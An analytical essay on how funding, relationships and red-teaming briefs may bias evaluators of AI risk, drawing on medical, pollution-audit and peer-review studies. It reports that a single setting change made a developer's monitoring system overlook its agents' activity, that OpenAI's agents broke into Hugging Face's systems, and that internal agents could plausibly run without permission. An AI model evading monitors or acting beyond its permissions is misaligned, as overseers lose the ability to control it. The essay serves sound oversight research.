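In medicine, researchers have compared thousands of studies by who paid for them. The largest summary is a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It pooled 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials. Sismondo gives its main results in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021). Industry-funded trials were more likely to report that a treatment worked (risk ratio 1.27) and to draw a favourable overall conclusion (risk ratio 1.34). A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60% of independently funded trials found that a treatment worked, about 76% of industry-funded trials would.

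The industry-funded trials assigned patients randomly and followed them up as well as the other trials did, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing which treatment each patient got. A reviewer who checked only whether each trial had followed proper procedure would have missed the sponsor effect.

The review does not prove that industry funding biases trials, though Sismondo thinks no other conclusion is possible. A company may spend its money on drugs that already look promising, while a public funder may test drugs that are less likely to work. Industry-funded trials would then succeed more often even if everyone ran them honestly. The review cannot rule this out because it compared trials that different people had chosen to run.

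A company can also design a trial that is likely to favor its drug. It can compare the drug with a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats an existing treatment, or with too low a dose of that treatment. It can choose patients who are likely to respond, or stop measuring before side effects appear. Every number in the published article may still be correct. A developer has similar choices when it tests whether a model helps novices make a weapon, since the result depends on who the novices are, how long they have, and whether the comparison group can use a search engine.

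More importantly, Sismondo argues that "funding is rarely just funding". Companies or their contractors usually design and analyse industry-funded trials, and often draft the articles. Contract research firms receive about 70 to 75% of what drug companies spend on trials. The closest equivalent in AI is therefore a developer's own risk report. An outside reviewer who takes a fee but designs the tests and writes the conclusions has more freedom than many of the academics named on drug trials, so the 1.27 figure could easily overstate the effect of a fee alone.

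More recent figures show the same pattern but come from an unusual sample. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) covers 600 heavily cited trials. Of the 409 with some industry funding, 89% favoured the sponsor's treatment. The share was 92% when industry was the only funder and 80% when it shared the cost. The risk ratio between these two groups is only 1.15, though the odds ratio is 2.9. Successful trials attract more citations, so the sample would contain many favourable results even if funding had no influence.

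*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* (Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibre-like ingredients. It found no significant link between funding and most of the health outcomes, or between funding and the overall conclusions, although industry funding was associated with the conclusions about weight gain. Only 11 of the trials had declared funding from outside the industry, and a comparison with so few would usually miss an effect as large as the one in the Cochrane review.

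### How readers discount sponsored research

Readers may correct for a sponsor's influence if they know about it. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They varied how well each trial was designed and, separately, whether the summary named a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health, or no one as the funder. The 269 doctors who replied thought the same trial was less rigorous when industry had paid for it, and had less confidence in its results. The odds that they would prescribe the drug were about half as high as when the government had paid.

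The doctors applied this discount to well-designed trials as well as poor ones. The right discount depends on how sponsorship produces favourable results, so it is hard to say whether theirs was too large. Suppose independent trials favour a drug 80% of the time if it works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. A doctor who starts at even odds should be 67% sure the drug works after a favourable result. If sponsorship raises those figures to 90% and 60%, the doctor should be only 60% sure. But if companies get more favourable results only because they test better drugs, a favourable result is as informative as one from an independent trial, and the doctor has no reason to discount it.

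Discounting every assessment that a developer has paid for also weakens developers' reason to pay for good work. A developer that hires a demanding evaluator gets little credit for it and may prefer a cheaper one. Readers also can't apply the discount when they don't know that a developer paid.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing experts with each other, which doesn't show who was right. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers could check auditors' reports against measurements the researchers took themselves. They also changed how the auditors were chosen and paid.

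Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment that randomly assigned about half of 473 such plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

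Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so that the plant could no longer pick a lenient one. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, in what the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the old system reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solids such as soot), while the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference is unlikely to be just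 the result of more honest auditors happening to work under the new system.

The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Plants that could no longer buy a clean report had a reason to pollute less. This is the strongest evidence in any of these fields that auditors' working terms can affect the harm itself as well as the reports.

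The experiment can't show which of the changes produced the result. Random assignment freed auditors from having to please a plant to get its business again. Paying them from a central pool stopped plants from withholding the fee or pushing it too low to cover a proper audit. Back-checks created a risk that a false reading might be discovered. Back-checks alone might have achieved nearly the whole effect, or auditors might have ignored them if plants had still done the choosing and paying. Testing those three changes in every combination would take eight groups of plants, and the researchers had two. The accuracy bonus was introduced later, but its effect can't be isolated either, because by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the back-checks were real.

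A reformer who copies only the easiest part of the package therefore can't expect the same result. In AI evaluation, some parts are much harder to copy than others. A central fund needs a law or an agreement between companies, though the payments are simple. Random assignment needs a large pool of evaluators who can all do the job. Back-checks need a correct answer that somebody else can measure. An independent team can rerun a test of whether a model completes a task, but it can't go back and measure whether the chance of a catastrophe was "very low".

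The readings reported by Gujarat's auditors clustered just under a legal limit, which suggests that many of them knew their reports were false. The forensic experts, by contrast, seem to have believed their own scores. Fear of being caught can deter someone from lying, but it may have little effect on someone who has sincerely come to see the evidence as the client does.

### Who pays AI evaluators

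Some AI evaluators refuse fees from the developers they assess. METR did so for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, so it had no fee to lose by reaching an unwelcome conclusion. But METR's staff use Anthropic's models every day, so free use of them is worth money to the organisation, which also depends on continued access.

METR's position resembles that of the experts in the forensic experiment in some ways. Its staff were in contact with one company for weeks, while the experts' contact lasted 15 minutes, and a rating such as "very low" leaves at least as much room for judgment as the PCL-R. But nobody hired METR to help one side win. The forensic experts knew that their client had an opponent in court, and feeling part of a team may have caused much of the effect. METR is a separate organisation with its own reputation to protect, and it has criticised Anthropic in public.

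Other evaluators are hired and paid by the developers they evaluate. In September 2026, soon after promising to admit embedded evaluators, Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues cite the announcement as an example of this kind of evaluation. A satisfied client can bring a consulting firm more work, an incentive that the lawyer in the forensic experiment only hinted at. But a consulting firm also has many other clients, so it may depend less on any one developer than a small specialist would, and it has more to lose from a scandal.

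Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the safety of their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings until the securities collapsed. AI developers have less choice for now because few evaluators have the skill to assess the most advanced models. As more firms enter the market, developers will be able to shop more easily for a lenient one.

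The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 most resemble Gujarat's old system. The state's ban on financial interests will stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but the developer can still choose its auditor. California's condition that an evaluator's pay must not depend on the result has a similar weakness. A plant in Gujarat did not need to tie the fee to a clean report, because it could hire a different auditor the next year.

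Funding can also influence a test before anyone uses it to judge a model. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding.

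Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted in January 2025 that the group should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Epoch was preparing a set of problems that OpenAI could not see, to check whether it had trained on the others. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That score does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the public version was a different model from the one OpenAI tested in December, and the two tests used different problems and amounts of computing power.

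FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, which is only indirectly related to danger, but the case shows how a sponsor's influence can differ from allegiance. A computer can check most of the answers, so an evaluator who wanted to please OpenAI would have had little room to bias the scoring. The concern was that OpenAI might have an advantage over other developers because it had seen the questions. For the first six weeks, readers also did not know who had paid, so they could not discount the result as the doctors in Kesselheim's study did.

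| Case | Who chose the evaluator | Who paid | Independent check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic experiment | Chance | The supposed client, with equal fees for both sides | No correct score, but both groups saw the same files |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Researchers' measurements |
| Gujarat, new system | Chance | A central pool | Back-checks that auditors knew about |
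| METR at Anthropic | METR and Anthropic by agreement | No fee, but free use of models | None for the overall risk |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | None announced |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI commissioned the problems from Epoch | OpenAI | Checkable answers; Epoch's later test |

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system close to Gujarat's new one. Developers would have to pay into a common fund, and an independent administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them as they completed agreed stages of the work. A developer could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeating tests, which would partly serve the purpose of back-checks, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto this. The administrator would choose evaluators mostly by expertise,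 with rotation where several qualified. Unlike in Gujarat, assignment would not be random, which would be hard to arrange with few qualified evaluators.

Existing institutions have different ways of separating the choice of reviewer from payment for the review. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm and choose the reviewer, while the firm pays. This requires no central fund, but it does require a regulator with the power to order the review. Meta pays for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, through a trust that Meta cannot revoke. Meta first put in $130 million to cover six years, but the board still relies on the company to add more. An AI developer that gave evaluators a similar endowment would have little financial influence over them at first, but more as the money ran out.

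## How the developer's name, staff and relationships affect evaluators

An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still knows whose system it is, often meets the people who built it, and may need their cooperation again. These influences can occur separately. A reviewer can read a report that carries a famous company's name without ever meeting its staff. A red-teamer can spend an afternoon with an engineer they will never see again. An organisation that evaluates the same developer every few months has a relationship to protect even when none of the developer's staff are present.

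### Knowing whose work it is

The best evidence on names comes from academic publishing, where they are easy to hide. Reviewers can see who wrote a paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. For *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (2017), Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin ran both systems side by side at a conference on web search and data mining. Four reviewers assessed each of 500 papers, and only two of the four could see the names.

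Reviewers who saw the names were more likely than those who did not to recommend papers from famous authors (odds ratio 1.63), top universities (1.58) and top companies (2.10). If 30% of reviewers would recommend a paper without knowing its source, an odds ratio of 2.10 means that about 47% would recommend it if they saw a top company's name.

*The role of author identities in peer review* points to published concerns about this experiment's design and methods. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see the names bid more often for papers from top institutions. The names may therefore have changed who reviewed a paper as well as what the reviewers thought of it.

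Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) separated those two effects in *Nobel and Novice*. They invited 3,300 researchers to review an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, his former student, who had 42. Smith's name attracted reviewers. According to *Pandora's Box*, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named only Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody, and 28.5% when it named only Inoua. (These are presumably percentages of those who replied, since only 821 of the 3,300 agreed.) The researchers then randomly assigned those who had accepted the anonymous invitation to review a copy that named Smith, Inoua or nobody. All three groups had accepted the same invitation, so differences in willingness to review could not explain differences in their verdicts.

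Of the reviewers who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

Differences in status smaller than that between a Nobel laureate and an unknown researcher have had smaller effects. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* describes a trial in which readers scored research abstracts from 0 to 100. Changing an abstract's source from a poor country to a rich one raised its score for strength of evidence by 1.35 points, which could have been chance. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes a survey in which 899 American professors of public health rated four abstracts, and a similar change clearly helped only one of them. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* warns that such studies are few and can reach incompatible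 conclusions.

A respected name can be useful information. If a developer reports that its staff read a thousand transcripts and found nothing alarming, a reviewer who can't see the transcripts has to decide how far to trust the staff, and the company's record is relevant to that. Huber's reviewers needed the name much less because they had the whole paper. Reviewers of AI risk usually see less of the evidence, so they have better reason to rely on the developer's reputation but less chance of noticing when it has misled them.

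Nobody seems to have tested how much a developer's name changes a judgment of AI risk. Evaluators might accept a weak argument from a company known for caution, or reject a sound one from a company known for carelessness. When they compare two major developers, both are likely to be famous, so the size of the Nobel effect is a poor guide to how much difference the two names would make to their judgments.

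### The makers in the room

An evaluator who meets the developer's staff learns what answer they hope for. When people change their answers because of what they think the organiser wants, psychologists call it a demand effect. The effect is hard to measure in an ordinary experiment because participants may guess the organiser's wishes without saying so.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth dealt with this by making the organiser's wishes explicit. They used 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing how much to invest in a gamble. Some participants got a weak hint, for example that the researchers expected people who read these instructions to invest more than usual, or in other cases less. Other participants got a strong hint, that they would do the researchers a favour by investing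 more, or in other cases less.

The two groups given opposite weak hints differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about 0.6 for strong hints. If people move in the direction of the hint, their behavior without one should fall between that of the two groups, so the gap limits how far an unspoken wish of similar strength could have shifted them.

For risk reviewers whose estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, those gaps would be 1.3 points and 6 points. A developer wants to push estimates only downward. If upward and downward hints were equally effective, the developer's hints would lower the average estimate by half of each gap, or about 0.65 points for a weak hint and 3 points for a strong one.

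Reviewers already know that a developer would like a low risk rating. Contact with staff matters more if it turns this knowledge into something like a request. "We think you'll find the safeguards hold up" does little more than hint at the developer's preference. If a staff member says "It would really help us if you could finish before Thursday's launch", they are asking for a favour. The request is about timing, but it leaves the evaluator to work out which findings would cause a delay.

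Expert evaluators may be less responsive than the participants in these experiments. Many of the tasks had no correct answer, so participants lost almost nothing by investing a little more to please the researchers. A reviewer who understates a risk may have to defend the estimate in public, and could be badly embarrassed if the system later causes harm. Evaluators also know that people will suspect them of being too friendly, and some will judge more harshly to compensate. Their answers violate the assumption behind the bounds, which is that an unprompted answer lies between the two hinted ones.

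There are also reasons to expect a larger effect among evaluators. The participants mostly dealt with researchers they would never meet and would not need again. An evaluator may have spent two weeks with an engineer who stayed late to fix a broken test, and refusing that engineer a favour is more awkward than ignoring instructions on a screen. Besides changing a number, the evaluator can oblige by softening an adjective, moving a criticism to an appendix, or deciding that a doubtful result isn't worth another week of argument.

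The evidence on experts who meet a client in person doesn't separate the effect of the meeting from other influences. The lawyers in the forensic experiment met the experts for only 15 minutes, but they also offered the prospect of more work. When Anthropic held follow-up conversations with five of its survey participants, all five ended up giving less alarming answers or no direct answer, but the conversations also clarified the question. To isolate the effect of presence, an experimenter would have to give two groups of evaluators the same explanation, with one group hearing it from a member of staff and the other reading it in a neutral note.

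### Factory auditors who return

Evaluators who expect to see a developer again have a further reason to stay on good terms. The closest large study of repeated contact is *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), in which Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international companies. They looked at which features of an audit were associated with more or fewer recorded violations.

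Audit teams recorded fewer violations when a member had been to the factory before or when all the members were men, and more when they had more training and experience. They also recorded fewer when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did, which fits the evidence from Gujarat.

The researchers did not assign the auditors at random, and nobody repeated the inspections to find out how many violations there really were. Improvements at a factory since the last audit would not explain why returning auditors in particular report fewer violations, because new auditors would see the same improvements. A returning auditor may have grown fond of the managers, or may not recheck a machine that was safe last time. Or the auditor may understand the factory better and no longer mistake an odd but harmless practice for a violation, in which case the lower count would be more accurate.

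Auditing experience and familiarity with a factory were associated with opposite results. An inspector who has visited 200 factories once each has a lot of experience but hardly any relationships with the factories. This combination is much harder to find in AI, because only a few developers build the most advanced systems and evaluators learn the job by working with them repeatedly. METR's *Updates* lists seven publications about Anthropic alone between October 2025 and November 2026, and METR also published its acceleration assessment. METR's staff are among the best-qualified people to examine Anthropic partly because they have done it so often.

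The result on all-male teams suggests that who the evaluators are can also affect what they find, though the reason is uncertain. Female workers may have been more willing to talk to a woman. AI evaluators often belong to the same professional circles as the people they evaluate, which may help them get candid answers but also make it harder to think badly of those people.

Personal connections can affect judgments that are supposed to be strict. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* cites research on Swedish medical grants, where applicants with a personal affiliation to a committee member had a success rate about 15% higher. SE Gyges (2026) raises the same concern in answering no to the question *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre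 with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify METR, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

An accountant with personal ties to a client has thousands of possible replacements, but an AI evaluator with no friends in the field might well lack the knowledge to do the job. Personal ties are therefore harder to avoid in AI evaluation, though no less likely to influence evaluators. METR disclosed its ties so readers can take them into account, but readers can't do much with the information without knowing who has which ties and who wrote which paragraphs.

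### What METR says about its relationships

The most direct evidence from the AI field is METR's account of how it produced its Frontier Risk Report in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but could not make themselves very hard to stop.

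The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information. It considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, when it had to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval.

Until a company approved its private information for publication, it could also leave the project without METR telling anyone. Readers know which four companies took part but cannot know whether a fifth joined and withdrew. The right to leave may have influenced METR's behaviour even if no company used it, since an evaluator has a reason to avoid antagonising a participant who can leave partway through.

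Participants could also redact or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR noted these changes only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR also explains that it accepted such terms because its work depends on strong relationships with the companies. That dependence affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it had "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. It tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between the companies. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions.

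A careful scientist might leave out a weakly supported claim about anyone. It would be more worrying if METR left out only unflattering claims and kept flattering ones that were just as weak. No single omission would matter, but together they would give readers too favourable a picture of the company. METR does not say whether it also left out weakly supported claims that were flattering.

METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this. Its candour is a good reason to believe it, since it volunteered facts that critics could use against it. But evaluators can report only the influences they notice, and the forensic experts also believed in their scores. METR can remember deciding not to fight over a redaction, but it would find it much harder to notice if months of friendly contact had made a worrying result seem less worrying.

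One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably right about access but not about money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. An organisation with that much money can afford to turn down a developer's fee, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model.

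### Embedded evaluators since autumn 2026

Embedded evaluators know the developer's name, work with its staff and need its goodwill, all at the same time. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems in March 2026, when one member of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

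Anthropic and OpenAI then promised longer arrangements. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access close to that of an employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

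Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto what the evaluators publish. Anthropic can still require redactions within categories of sensitive information that the parties set in advance. This power is narrower than a right to remove anything private, but Anthropic decides what falls within the categories, and one such as "information about training" could be read narrowly or very broadly.

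Anthropic says an evaluator should have no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Financial independence is easy to check. Operational independence is a strange requirement for people who work at Anthropic's desks and on its computers, with permissions it grants. Anthropic presumably means that an evaluator should be able to survive without the contract. METR probably could, but it could not continue this work without Anthropic's consent.

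METR's acceleration assessment overlapped with the new arrangement. Brinsa dates METR's access for that project from 12 August to 29 October, so most of it came before the October announcement. METR controlled its methods and conclusions and got more access than it had expected. But it wrote that Anthropic's redactions forced readers to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would strengthen evaluators' position. The developer would grant any request for information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to explain. Assessments would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive material, but the evaluator would keep editorial control so that nobody could remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Serious or unresolved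 concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body.

| Arrangement | Access | Control of what the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Four companies' best internal models and private information | No company approval of the report, but silent exit and redaction of any private information |
| METR's acceleration assessment | Records and interviews; Anthropic could decline requests | METR controlled conclusions; Anthropic could redact any private information |
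| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff | No veto; redactions in preset categories, which Anthropic interprets |
| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | Comparable to relevant staff, with reasons for any refusal | Evaluator keeps editorial control; narrow right to redact |

Some of their suggestions for reassuring developers would weaken this position. One is an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. It might persuade a nervous company to join a voluntary system, but it would bring back the problem METR described in its Frontier Risk Report. The company would also have much more to hide after a continuous assessment.

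### What closeness reveals and what it may cost

The early embedded assessments found flaws that outsiders would probably have missed. In the March exercise, METR discovered that changing a single setting could make Anthropic's software misclassify its own agents' activity, so the monitoring system was much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and also found several new vulnerabilities.

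Closeness to the developer also helps evaluators detect selective disclosure. An evaluator who receives documents by email has little chance of noticing that one is missing, while one who works in the building can compare the documents with what staff do and may hear about the missing one in conversation. Charnock and colleagues think employees may tell embedded evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management. In the investigation at OpenAI, the evaluators asked how the company had compiled the data they were analysing, then requested a fuller set of transcripts.

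Access can also make conclusions more precise. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the breadth and depth of METR's work on the Frontier Risk Report let it put a bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Having fewer caveats is an improvement if better evidence has made them unnecessary. But evaluators could also drop caveats because they have grown more trusting of the people who supplied the evidence, and the finished report would look the same either way.

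An invented example shows roughly how much embedded evaluators would have to leave out before the public learned less from them than from remote evaluators. Suppose a developer has 100 serious flaws. Remote evaluators find 40 and clearly report 95% of those, so the public hears about 38. Embedded evaluators find 70. If friendliness or fear of losing access led them to leave out 45% of those, the public would still hear about 38 or 39. Nothing METR has described suggests omissions on that scale.

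This comparison suits concrete flaws, which the developer can reproduce and which are hard to explain away. It is much less reassuring about overall ratings. When an evaluator rates a risk "low" or "moderate", the rating doesn't separate what they noticed from what they played down. A small change in attitude could determine the rating even if the evaluator had reported every flaw. The public would probably also trust the rating more because of the evaluator's exceptional access, so a mistake might do more damage than the same mistake by an outsider.

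METR's record gives some reason to doubt that familiarity has made it lenient. In its May review, METR (2026), it concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim about automated research. Its strongest disagreement with Anthropic came in November, after their longest and closest contact so far. If METR had followed the pattern of the returning factory auditors, its criticisms should have become milder. But the questions had also changed, METR had seen more evidence, and Anthropic's models were closer to a threshold than they had been in the earlier reviews. An equally independent team with no history at the company might have been even harsher.

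Kalkar and colleagues worry about a less personal influence. They argue that evaluation inside companies, on the companies' terms, encourages a narrow, developer-centred view of what evaluation is for. An embedded team naturally studies what it can see from the office, such as how agents behave on internal networks, and is badly placed to see what happens when a hospital or a recruitment firm uses the finished system. The team could be completely fair about everything it examined and still leave the public with a distorted sense of which dangers matter.

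Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to examiners inside banks. The comparison helps describe their access, but bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes a report. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over the company. American law also bars certain senior examiners from taking paid work with a bank for a year after supervising it. Charnock and colleagues mention such rules as a model for keeping a developer's secrets from its competitors. A similar rule for evaluators would also give them less reason to impress a possible employer.

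Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by 15 December 2026 on what governments could do for embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would make evaluators much less dependent on the developer's goodwill. They would still get to know the developer's staff, though, and laws are unlikely to stop them from liking some of the people they work with.

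## How task briefs and access limits steer red-teamers

Most red-teamers work outside the developer's office, with a written brief, a deadline and an account on some version of the system. Even those with no feelings about the developer may find roughly what it expected, because the developer has decided where they look and what tools and access they have.

### What goes into a brief

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says that a brief may cover the model's known abilities and limits, its existing safeguards, the risks to test first, and how to record results. OpenAI's internal teams usually choose the first priorities because they have seen the early test results, and the outside testers can then add to or refine the list. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour.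 For the image generator DALL-E 3, misinformation and bias mattered more.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend giving red-teamers starting hypotheses about who might harm whom, and how. They write that these can "anchor the findings of a red teaming exercise", which they mean favorably, since a hypothesis gives people a clear reason to test one area rather than another. But a red-teamer testing a hypothesis about election misinformation has less time to notice a problem with medical advice.

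The developer also decides what counts as a finding. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or related work, most of them inside companies or universities. One outside expert, who tested a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and checked whether the chatbot would repeat them. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice in ordinary words could pass that test. The same expert recalled a manager who told testers to skip any method already described online, because the engineers would have fixed it. Testers who followed that instruction would have missed any published method that still worked.

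Unwritten instructions can matter as much as written ones. A contract red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that his boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defending team should win. Another said leaders ordered his team to stop after it exposed a flaw the defenders couldn't fix. These are individual recollections, so they can't show how common such pressure is.

Finally, the developer chooses which version of the system red-teamers test. A version without safeguards shows what the model can do but not how well the safeguards will hold, while one with every safeguard on may hide dangerous abilities. An early snapshot may be less capable than the model the public gets. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge all three problems and suggest matching the version to the purpose of the test. This is reasonable as long as readers of the results know which version was tested.

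In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the field looks mostly for flaws in individual models and overlooks harms that arise when models, users and their surroundings interact. A red-teamer who receives only a chat window and a list of forbidden outputs can hardly look for those harms.

### Directed and open-ended testing

One remedy is to give red-teamers no list and let them explore, which sometimes works well. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech found that it occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked, which OpenAI counts as a newly discovered risk. But red-teamers without a list also drift towards familiar harms and easy successes, so many of them may find the same thing.

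Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) generated a separate brief for each conversation by randomly combining up to five settings, such as the rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate, and the demographic group to target. The red-teamers still chose their own topic. The 225 participants produced 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models.

The researchers compared a sample of the STAR conversations with conversations from two more open-ended exercises, one by Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacker convention, and sorted them all into 20 clusters by subject. They concluded that open-ended instructions had not produced broader coverage. Their counts support this only in part. The three largest clusters held 56% of the STAR conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's, so the DEF CON conversations were spread somewhat more evenly.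 There is better evidence that the directed red-teamers followed their briefs, which led them mainly to gender bias, racism and medical topics. The exercises also used different people and different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the briefs.

Weidinger and colleagues included a fourth set of conversations, which ordinary users had flagged for bad model behavior. About 30% of these fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with about 1% of the STAR conversations and even less of the other two exercises. Users flag annoying answers as well as harmful ones, so red-teamers shouldn't try to match their complaints exactly. Still, neither kind of brief steered red-teamers toward the area users flagged most often.

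The choice of judges mattered too. People from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 50% of the hate-speech conversations, compared with 41% for people from outside the group. A developer could therefore lower its count of failures by almost a fifth by using judges from outside the group instead of from within it, without changing the model or the red-teamers.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on briefs, though it used AI agents instead of people. Feffer, Qian and colleagues first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions varied in thirteen ways, including length, definitions of harm, time limits and incentives. They then took five real briefs written for human red-teamers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university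 KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A model rewrote each brief for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail, which made 45 briefs. For each brief, the same attacking model sent 100 prompts to each of five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

| Feature of the brief | Share of attempts that succeeded |
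|---|---|
| Harm named broadly, more narrowly, or very specifically | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without worked examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without definitions of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

For some types of harm, the difference between broad and specific briefs was larger than the averages show. On one well-defended model, attempts to elicit physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the brief named the harm broadly, but about 5% of the time when it was more specific. The specific requests probably triggered refusals that vaguer ones avoided. A developer that asked red-teamers to test one notorious danger could therefore get a result that understates the risk of physical harm in general. For psychological harm, however, the most specific briefs had the highest success rate.

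The figures for examples and definitions are much weaker evidence than 20,812 attempts suggest. Feffer and colleagues assigned the harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original briefs, so any other difference between those briefs could explain the gap. The four features in the table also accounted for only about 6% of the variation in results.

Feffer and colleagues also estimate that switching to another kind of harm typically changes the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as switching to another target model (1.31). From a starting rate of 17%, those factors would give about 20% and 21%. The estimate for harms doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because a brief about a different harm tests something different, and a model may really be safer in one area than in another. A developer can still change its headline figure considerably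 by choosing which harms to include.

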